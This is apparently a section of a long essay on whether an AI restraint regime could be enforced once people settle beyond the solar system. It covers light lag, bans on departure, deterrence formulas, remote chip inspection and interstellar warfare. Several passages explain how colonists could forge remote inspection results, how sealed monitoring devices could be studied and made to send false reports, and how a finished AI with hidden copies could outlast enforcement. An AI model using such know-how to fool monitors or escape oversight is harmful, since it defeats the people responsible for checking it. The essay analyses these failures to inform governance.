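Some settlers might leave the solar system without launching a starship, by moving from one comet to the next over thousands of years. If the Oort cloud holds a trillion comets, as some astronomers estimate, they are about 16 AU apart on average, little more than half the distance from the Sun to Neptune. No single move would look like an escape, and light lag would grow from 4 to 7 hours in the Kuiper belt to more than a year in the outer Oort cloud. The settlers would need nuclear power, since sunlight at the cloud's inner edge is four million times weaker than at Earth.

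A regime could base a legal boundary on how long communication with Earth takes. If every settlement had to be close enough to get an answer from Earth within a day, the boundary would be about 87 AU from the Sun. A limit of a month would put the boundary at about 2,600 AU, inside the Oort cloud. But people just inside either boundary would be almost as hard to police as people just outside it.

Police who had to travel from Earth could not enforce limits anywhere near the outer edge of the Oort cloud. Allowing five weeks for detection and a decision, even ships that could accelerate at 0.01 g could stop a two-year project only within about 600 AU, and a five-year project only within about 3,900 AU. They would need 25 years to reach the cloud's outer edge. A regime that let people settle there would have almost as little power over them as over colonists at another star.

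Some writers think the important threshold comes much earlier. JordanStone, in *JordanStone's quick takes*, guesses that the point of no return is "somewhere around a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars". Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) against starting any effectively irreversible expansion, such as independent colonies that could expand further, wherever they are, until people have demonstrated strong safeguards against suffering. On this approach, officials would watch what a settlement could build rather than how far away it was. An independent town on Mars would worry them more than a research station in the Kuiper belt that needed supplies every few years.

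### Why a government would want a ban

Robin Hanson expects a struggle over departures even if nobody is worried about AI. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that humanity will have a strong world government within a few centuries. People have accepted rules on an ever larger scale since they lived in foraging bands, and they rarely abolish a government power when it fails. Hanson's example is the war on drugs.

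He expects such a government to manage economic competition, population growth and the drift of human values. Independent colonies would threaten that control, because they could drop the rules, grow faster and eventually outcompete the home system's industries. They would also lower the status of the people in charge.

The government could try to control the colonies instead of banning them, but Hanson thinks this would be very hard. Colonists could not wait years for permission, and giving them an equal vote would slow every decision for everyone. One lasting failure of control could undo every success, and failures would become more likely as colonies multiplied, spread out and gained better technology. He concludes that rulers who valued their regulations would be strongly tempted to forbid interstellar settlement. The ban would put their civilisation at a disadvantage if it met an expanding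 alien one, but he thinks this might not happen for a billion years, which is too far off to worry most governments.

Hanson's prediction depends on a world government that may never exist, and he does not say that a ban would be good. If he is right, an AI restraint regime would have powerful allies to help stop departures, but some of them would care more about protecting their own position than about preventing a dangerous AI.

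Armstrong and Sandberg list people who would resist being kept in the solar system. Some would want to spread happy lives or a religion across the universe, some would love space travel, and others would be criminals or oppressed people trying to escape. Most of them would not be looking for a profit, so they might want to leave even if investors were discouraged because, as one reader of Overcoming Bias argued, colonies would nearly always cost the home system more than they returned.

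### Keeping the ban for centuries

A ban would have to last through wars, coups, economic collapses and long periods when nothing seemed to be wrong. Because small yearly risks add up, the regime would have to keep the yearly chance of a successful escape below about 1 in 4,700 to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. If people made ten attempts a year, it could let through no more than about one in 47,000.

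Closed borders on Earth have not stopped everyone from leaving. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people a year escaped from North Korea, the country with the strictest limits on leaving. The number arriving in the South has since fallen sharply, from about 2,900 in 2009 to 63 in 2021, after the government had sealed the border during the COVID-19 pandemic. Starships are easier to spot than people crossing a river at night, but even one escape by starship would matter far more than 63 escapes on foot.

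States have sometimes chosen to stop expanding, as imperial Rome and Ming China did. China's ban on private sea trade lasted from 1371 to 1567, but smugglers evaded it throughout, often with the help of local officials. Officials who policed departures from the solar system would face similar temptations, especially if the fugitives could pay them or offer them a place on board.

Better surveillance would reduce escapes, but the watchers would need access to every large laser, reactor and shipyard, and some way to stop a launch within minutes. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone considers limiting how much energy and material any one group may own, with an enforcer that owns more than everyone else. He admits the enforcer might become corrupt and that its powers would conflict with people's freedom. His limit might stop a 15-tonne probe from leaving at 80 per cent of light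 speed, but not a small sail.

A regime that could stop anyone from leaving the solar system would have no outside rival to restrain it, and its subjects could not flee. People have often escaped bad governments by emigrating, and the threat of losing them has sometimes made rulers behave better. Harsh rule would also make more people want to leave, so the regime would need even closer surveillance. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, imagines an extreme case in which a stable central government keeps colonists close to one standard personality for a million years. Such a government would face few escape attempts, but it would have destroyed much of what limits on AI are meant to protect.

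Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government determined to prevent escapes would do best to send "police probes" to other stars and galaxies first, to stop anyone else from settling there. This is close to Forethought's idea of sending an enforcer with every ship. The probes would stop settlers whose launch the government had missed, but the government would have to break its own ban on leaving and trust machines that it could no longer supervise.

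A temporary ban is easier to defend than a permanent one, since people could lift it later but could not call back a colony. Waiting would also put few galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the expansion of the universe makes about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year, so a ban of 1,000 years would lose about one in five million. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might want to settle beforehand what should be true for all their descendants. A ban could give them time to do that. But its founders would have to decide who could end it and on what evidence, since the officials who enforced it would lose their power when it ended.

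## What remains of enforcement between the stars

Suppose a ban on leaving fails, or officials lift it, and people settle at Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light-years away. An enforcer on Earth would wait years to learn anything about the colony, and years or decades more to act on it.

### A violation at Alpha Centauri

Imagine that the colonists start a forbidden AI project and that an informer among them reports it the same day. Without an informer Earth might never find out, because no telescope in the solar system could pick out the colony's computers by their heat. The report reaches Earth after 4.4 years. If officials launch a force at once, the number of years from the start of the violation to the force's arrival is

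$$T = d\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance in light-years and β is the ship's speed as a share of light speed.

| Event | Force at 10% of light speed | Force at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Colonists begin the project | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| News reaches Earth and the force leaves | Year 4.4 | Year 4.4 |
| Force arrives | Year 48 | Year 13 |
| Earth learns what happened | Year 53 | Year 18 |

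Even a force that travelled at almost the speed of light would arrive 8.8 years after the violation. Colonists who started from a copied model might finish in two years, before anyone on Earth had heard of the project. A five-year project would have about seven months left when the news reached Earth.

These figures are too optimistic for the enforcer, because the formula ignores the time a ship spends speeding up and braking. A ship whose engine ran at 0.01 g all the way could reach Mars in about a month, but it would take 41 years to reach Alpha Centauri and would never exceed about 21 per cent of light speed.

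Officials could at least ask for an explanation without delaying the force. If they sent a question on the day the ship left, travelling at 10 per cent of light speed, the colonists' answer would reach it eight years into its flight, with 36 years to go. The ship would probably carry only enough fuel to stop once, so the crew could not turn back, but if the explanation was satisfactory they could arrive as visitors instead of police.

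Meanwhile, the colony would grow. The next table assumes it used one megawatt when the project began, enough to run about 1,000 H100 chips.

| Industry doubles every | Growth after 13 years | Power then | Growth after 48 years | Power then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,400 times | 9.4 gigawatts | 4 × 10^14 times | 4 × 10^11 gigawatts |
| 2 years | 97 times | 97 megawatts | 19 million times | 19,000 gigawatts |
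| 5 years | 6 times | 6 megawatts | 820 times | 820 megawatts |
| 10 years | 2.5 times | 2.5 megawatts | 29 times | 29 megawatts |

Physical limits would probably end the fastest case early. An industry of 4 × 10^11 gigawatts would use about 2,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so no planet could hold it. Yearly doubling on a planet like Earth would have to stop before year 37. The colonists could continue in open space, where the same industry would need less than a millionth of the light from the system's brightest star, but they would have to mine, move and assemble everything without falling behind schedule.

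If the colony grew more slowly, the force might be stronger than the colony. A 1,000-tonne ship braking from 10 per cent of light speed over a year, with the kind of fusion engine Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, would need an exhaust power of roughly 12,000 gigawatts. That is over three times the world's electricity output and more than the colony would have in most of the cases above. A ship that kept some fuel in reserve could burn a data centre with its engine. However, a finished AI with copies hidden around the system would survive the loss of any one building, and the force's reinforcements would be at least 44 years away.

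### Law and government across light-years

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023) examines what authority a government could keep over people who leave the solar system. He asks whether a proposed system fits existing law, whether governments have accepted anything like it before, and whether people could run it in space. He does not calculate a distance at which government fails.

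The Outer Space Treaty's rules on jurisdiction, supervision and inspection also apply between the stars, but Haqq-Misra doubts that governments could supervise a starship in the usual way. The treaty's right of inspection refers to visits, and he thinks sending a representative to another star may be infeasible. Countries might also choose different stars, and then few would ask to inspect each other.

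Remote inspection would be possible but weak. Officials on Earth could ask the colonists to rerun a randomly chosen piece of a chip's work, but the answer would take 8.8 years, long enough for the colonists to forge almost anything. A sealed device that chose the chips itself and reported automatically would cut the delay to 4.4 years, but the colonists would have decades to study it and learn to make it send false reports. If it stopped reporting, officials would wait 8.8 years for an explanation they could not verify.

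Haqq-Misra also reads the treaty as barring weapons everywhere beyond Earth orbit, with a possible exception for equipment that peaceful explorers need. On that reading, a force sent to Alpha Centauri would itself break the law. But the treaty's peaceful-use clause refers to the Moon and other celestial bodies, so lawyers could argue that a ship between stars may carry weapons until it lands.

Haqq-Misra expects new law to be hard to make. Spacefaring countries refused to ratify the Moon Agreement, largely because it called for sharing the Moon's wealth under an international regime. The United States, Turkey, Israel and Venezuela stayed out of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because it gave an international authority control over mining the seabed. Countries active in Antarctica built their own treaty system outside the United Nations and gave no authority to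 a higher body. His working hypothesis, drawn from these cases, is that the major spacefaring countries will resist any new organisation with power over them, and that too few will join new space treaties for the treaties to matter.

The hypothesis implies poor prospects for an AI restraint regime that needs a single interstellar authority. But two of his main cases concern dividing resources, and some countries expected to lose money. Limits on AI are meant to prevent a danger that all countries share, which makes nuclear treaties a closer comparison. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of them admit international inspectors.

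Haqq-Misra's "hard constraints" are less open to argument. People must have the technology to survive, a believable political route from present institutions to the proposed ones, and a way to live within what their habitat can supply. An interstellar mission would have to supply itself and pass management and expertise from one generation to the next for longer than people have done on any large project. He concludes that the delay may make it unavoidable for crews to make some decisions themselves.

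Earth's government would therefore keep its legal jurisdiction, but people at the colony would hold whatever actual authority there was. Earth could also no longer use an embargo to enforce limits. Any colony that survived without supplies would already have passed most of the stages by which a Mars settlement might escape control, although it might still be unable to make advanced chips.

Kevin Kohler goes further in *Cosmic anarchy and its consequences*. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post for the consultancy Arb Research, cites his essay for the claim that no government in the solar system could rule a colony for long beyond, at most, "the closest handful of stars". The post treats Kohler's case as powerful but not conclusive. A message to a star such as Alpha Centauri or Sirius and its reply would take between 9 and 17 years in total. Kohler's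 three-month limit for empires would exclude even these stars, so the exception for nearby stars depends on people learning to govern with far longer delays.

The post suggests that a government which understood this might send machines to gather energy and materials and bring them home, instead of founding colonies. The machines would have to be unable to found a self-sufficient settlement, or trustworthy enough not to. Moving resources between stars would waste some of them, and machines would defend themselves less well than a settled community, but the government would keep control of what it gained. The plan might also conflict with a regime's limits on AI, because the machines would have to work for decades without supervision as they built industry around another star and perhaps copied themselves to reach the next one. An AI able to direct them might be just the sort of system that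 the regime forbids.

### Whether attackers or defenders would win

A government that could not rule a colony might still try to defeat it. The fullest argument that it would fail is in an essay on war between galaxies that the AI researcher Beren Millidge published in November 2025. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, later presented the argument to a wider audience.

Millidge imagines two equally matched civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has no useful technology left to invent. He concludes that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking, because each of the attacker's three main weapons has a serious weakness.

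- Lasers would arrive without warning, and by his figures could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would be aiming at where targets had been five million years before the beam arrived. Stars and planets follow predictable orbits, whereas habitats that changed course at random could be almost anywhere.
- Missiles at nearly the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. A defender would only have to blind them or push them slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching them.
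- Invasion ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would point towards the defenders for thousands of years. Any survivors would then face an established industry with no supplies of their own.

A prepared civilisation would spread billions of habitats through its galaxy, so attacking it would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He allows that a surprise attack could cripple a civilisation whose industry clustered around stars and planets, and that a young civilisation would take far fewer resources to destroy than a mature one. An attacker might also fight out of hatred or ideology, even if it lost more than it gained.

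*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, disputes several steps in Millidge's argument. Its best objection is that an infrared laser beam from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would be more than 50 million kilometres across by the time it reached Andromeda, not a few hundred as Millidge supposed. The critique's formula implies that a beam that narrow needs a mirror nearly two-thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique's own figure for the mirror's width is at least a thousand times larger, so its calculations need checking too. Weaker lasers would help the defender, and the critique accepts that Millidge's conclusion probably still holds.

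The critique also argues that pushing a missile aside would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for one weighing a million tonnes. But the missile would carry about a million times that much at 90 per cent of light speed, so the defender would still use far less energy than the attacker. A more important objection is that Millidge's result depends partly on his assumption that the two sides are equal, whereas an enforcer and a new colony would start out very unequal.

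JordanStone argued the opposite before he changed his mind. He pointed out that countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He expected destructive technology to stay ahead, so that some weapon would eventually overcome every defence. For example, a self-replicating probe might observe the defences around a star and redesign itself to beat them. An AI that did not care about its own survival could use a weapon such as vacuum decay, which would destroy everyone, including itself.

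Vacuum decay remains an exception if it is possible. The argument about probes is weaker, because defenders could also observe the probes and redesign their own weapons, and they would have far more material to work with.

The two writers also disagreed about when settlements would be most vulnerable. JordanStone thought that star systems might favour defenders at first and attackers later, once a civilisation could use all the energy of its star. Millidge's reasoning implies that young settlements are vulnerable and become safer as they grow and spread out.

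### A new colony under attack

Most of Millidge's defences need age, wealth or distance, and a new colony at Alpha Centauri would have little of any of them. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between neighbouring stars, because attackers could aim with information that was years old instead of millions of years old.

Lasers would still be difficult to use. To light a spot one kilometre wide at Alpha Centauri, an infrared laser would need a mirror about 100,000 kilometres across. A 1,000-kilometre mirror could light a spot 100 kilometres wide, but matching a thousand times the strength of sunlight over that area would take about 3,000 times the world's electricity output. The observations used to aim the beam would be 8.8 years old by the time it arrived. A building on a planet would still be in its predicted position, but a floating habitat that had changed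 its speed by one metre a second could be roughly 280,000 kilometres away from where it was expected.

Missiles would be a much greater danger. A one-tonne missile at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of about 3,300 megatons of TNT, and launching it would take at least as much electricity as the world uses in six weeks. If the colonists saw the launch, they would have 4.4 years to prepare. They might scatter dust in the missile's path, since a one-gram grain would strike it with the energy of more than three kilotons of TNT.

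Without that warning, a young colony would have little chance. A one-gigawatt laser with a 10-metre mirror could not focus its beam to a spot one kilometre wide until the missile was within 4 million kilometres, 27 seconds before impact. In that time it could not push the missile far enough off course to miss a planet.

Millidge's conclusion therefore gives a new colony little protection against destruction, especially if its people all live on one planet. But destroying a colony is a poor way to enforce a rule. A missile would kill people who opposed the project or had never heard of it along with those who ran it. It would also arrive too late to destroy every copy of a finished AI.

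Seizing the computers would require a force that could stop at the destination, so the weaknesses of invasion ships apply even at this distance. If a ship took a year to brake, defenders could see its exhaust throughout that year. The crew would then have to search a whole star system for chips that a few hundred people could have hidden.

Earth would be vulnerable too. Its predictable orbit makes it easy to target, and a colony with the industry to build fast missiles could threaten billions of people. A war between young neighbours might therefore favour whoever attacked first, which would make both sides more likely to attack on a false report.

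### Threats that take decades

If force arrived too late to stop a project, Earth could still threaten to punish the people who started it. The colonists would enjoy the benefits first, so the threat would deter them only if

$$q\,C\,(1 - r)^{t} > G$$

As before, *q* is the chance that violators are punished, *C* is how bad the punishment would be for them, and *G* is how much they would gain from success. The punishment comes after *t* years, and *r* is how much less they care about it for each year of delay. If the punishment is ten times as bad as the gain is good, a 10 per cent chance of immediate punishment is enough to deter them. If they also care 5 per cent less for each year of delay, a punishment 13 years away would need a chance of about 20 per cent to deter them, and one 48 years away would not deter them even if it were certain.

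People who cared about their grandchildren as much as themselves would still take the threat seriously. An AI that planned centuries ahead might too, if it thought it would lose the fight. But a project leader who was 50 at the start would be 98 when the slower force arrived, and most of the people it punished would have been children or unborn at the start.

The colonists would also doubt that Earth would carry out the threat. Its purpose is to prevent the forbidden AI, and once that AI exists, punishment cannot undo its creation. Years after the threat had failed, officials would have to spend a great deal to attack people who might strike back. The government that made the threat might have fallen before news of the violation reached Earth.

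A government might punish one colony to warn the others. That worked better for empires, whose governors heard within months or a few years what had happened to a rebel. If a force took 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, a colony ten light-years from there would learn of the punishment at least 58 years after the violation, and could have finished its own project long before then.

Earth could make the threat more believable by giving up its choice over whether to launch and having missiles launch automatically when a report of a violation arrived. But a forged report or a faulty sensor could then kill an innocent colony, and nobody could recall missiles that carried no fuel for stopping, although a radio command might make them swerve. Weapons stationed at the colony would remove the delay, but somebody there would have to control them, which would again require resident inspectors or Forethought's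 nightwatchman.

Wiblin suggests that a civilisation that wanted another to stop doing something would probably need fewer resources to negotiate or trade than to go to war. That is plausible between galaxies, since both sides can wait. Ten rounds of offer and reply with Alpha Centauri would take 88 years, so bargaining might settle how a colony used an AI it already had, but could hardly prevent the colony from building one.

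### Influence without force

Trade between stars would consist mostly of information, because signals cost far less to send than cargo. Earth could offer scientific results, designs, medical knowledge and entertainment to colonies that kept the rules, and withhold them from those that did not. The delay would weaken this pressure as well. Forethought gives the example of a trade between Earth and Andromeda in which one side keeps its part of the deal for two million years before it learns that the other has cheated.

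At Alpha Centauri, a colony that broke its promises would keep receiving Earth's messages for 8.8 years. It would take 4.4 years for Earth to find out, and messages already on their way would go on arriving for another 4.4. More generally, a colony that cares a fraction *r* less about each later year has a reason to keep a bargain only if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1 - r)^{2d}}$$

where *b* is what it receives each year, *c* is what keeping the rules costs it, and *d* is the distance in light-years. With *r* at 5 per cent, the exchange must be worth about 1.6 times its cost at Alpha Centauri, 8 times at 20 light-years and 170 times at 50. Mutual advantage could therefore hold nearby colonies to an agreement but would fade quickly farther out. It would also fail against the worst violation, because colonists with a superintelligence might expect it to discover anything that Earth could tell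 them.

Colonies could also rely on reputation, sharing reports about which of their neighbours allowed independent inspectors and refusing software or visitors from the others. The reports would be years old and come mostly from the colonies themselves, so a colony might keep a good reputation long after it stopped deserving one.

Information could still save lives without changing anyone's incentives. Researchers on Earth could send colonists evidence of how AI projects had gone wrong and methods for detecting such projects in their own system. Colonists would be the first to die if a local project escaped control, so many of them would want to stop it. Colonists could also warn Earth. If a hostile AI at Alpha Centauri sent probes at half the speed of light, a report sent when they left would arrive 4.4 years before they did. A hostile transmission, however, could arrive as early as the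 report.

Rules that settlers adopt before leaving avoid the delay. Ancient Jerusalem's calendar, an example that The Space Review mentions, depended on officials who watched for the new moon and sent out messengers. Jewish communities too far away to hear in time kept an extra day of some festivals to be safe. Later a calculated calendar, which tradition dates to the fourth century, let every community work out the dates for itself. The calculation works because the Moon's motion hardly changes, but a rule against dangerous AI would need new interpretations as algorithms improved, and colonists would have to make them without waiting for Earth.

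Haqq-Misra describes a legal idea, the "celestial subjectivity model", that could also work in other star systems. Under this model, "outer space" in the Outer Space Treaty would mean the space beyond whichever planet people call home. Colonists bound by the treaty would have to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit around their own planet, and could not carry arms away from it. Settlers could adopt limits on AI in the same way, as their own law rather than an order from Earth. Haqq-Misra notes that a country bound by a treaty can obey it, withdraw from it or ignore it, and colonists would have the same choices.

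Governments could also choose who goes. The Arb Research post describes selecting settlers with particular values as an indirect form of control that would probably not last. A reader replied that if people could lock in their values permanently, governments would have less need to rule colonies directly. Human settlers could not do this reliably over a flight of four centuries, the time a ship would need at 1 per cent of light speed. Software could keep fixed goals for longer, but it would raise the same doubts as a nightwatchman. A mixed crew from rival countries might be safer, because each group would have reasons to report the others, at least until their descendants became one people.

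The easiest rule to enforce would be a limit on the chips a ship carries. Inspectors in the solar system could count every chip aboard before the ship left, and nobody could deliver more during the flight. If 1,000 H100s ran throughout a 44-year journey and failed at 9 per cent a year, only about 16 would still work on arrival, though spares in storage would last much longer. A colony with few chips would have to build its own industry, which might take decades, before it could train a dangerous system. The limit would stop working once the colony opened its first chip factory, and Earth would learn of the factory at least 4.4 years later, if the colonists reported it.
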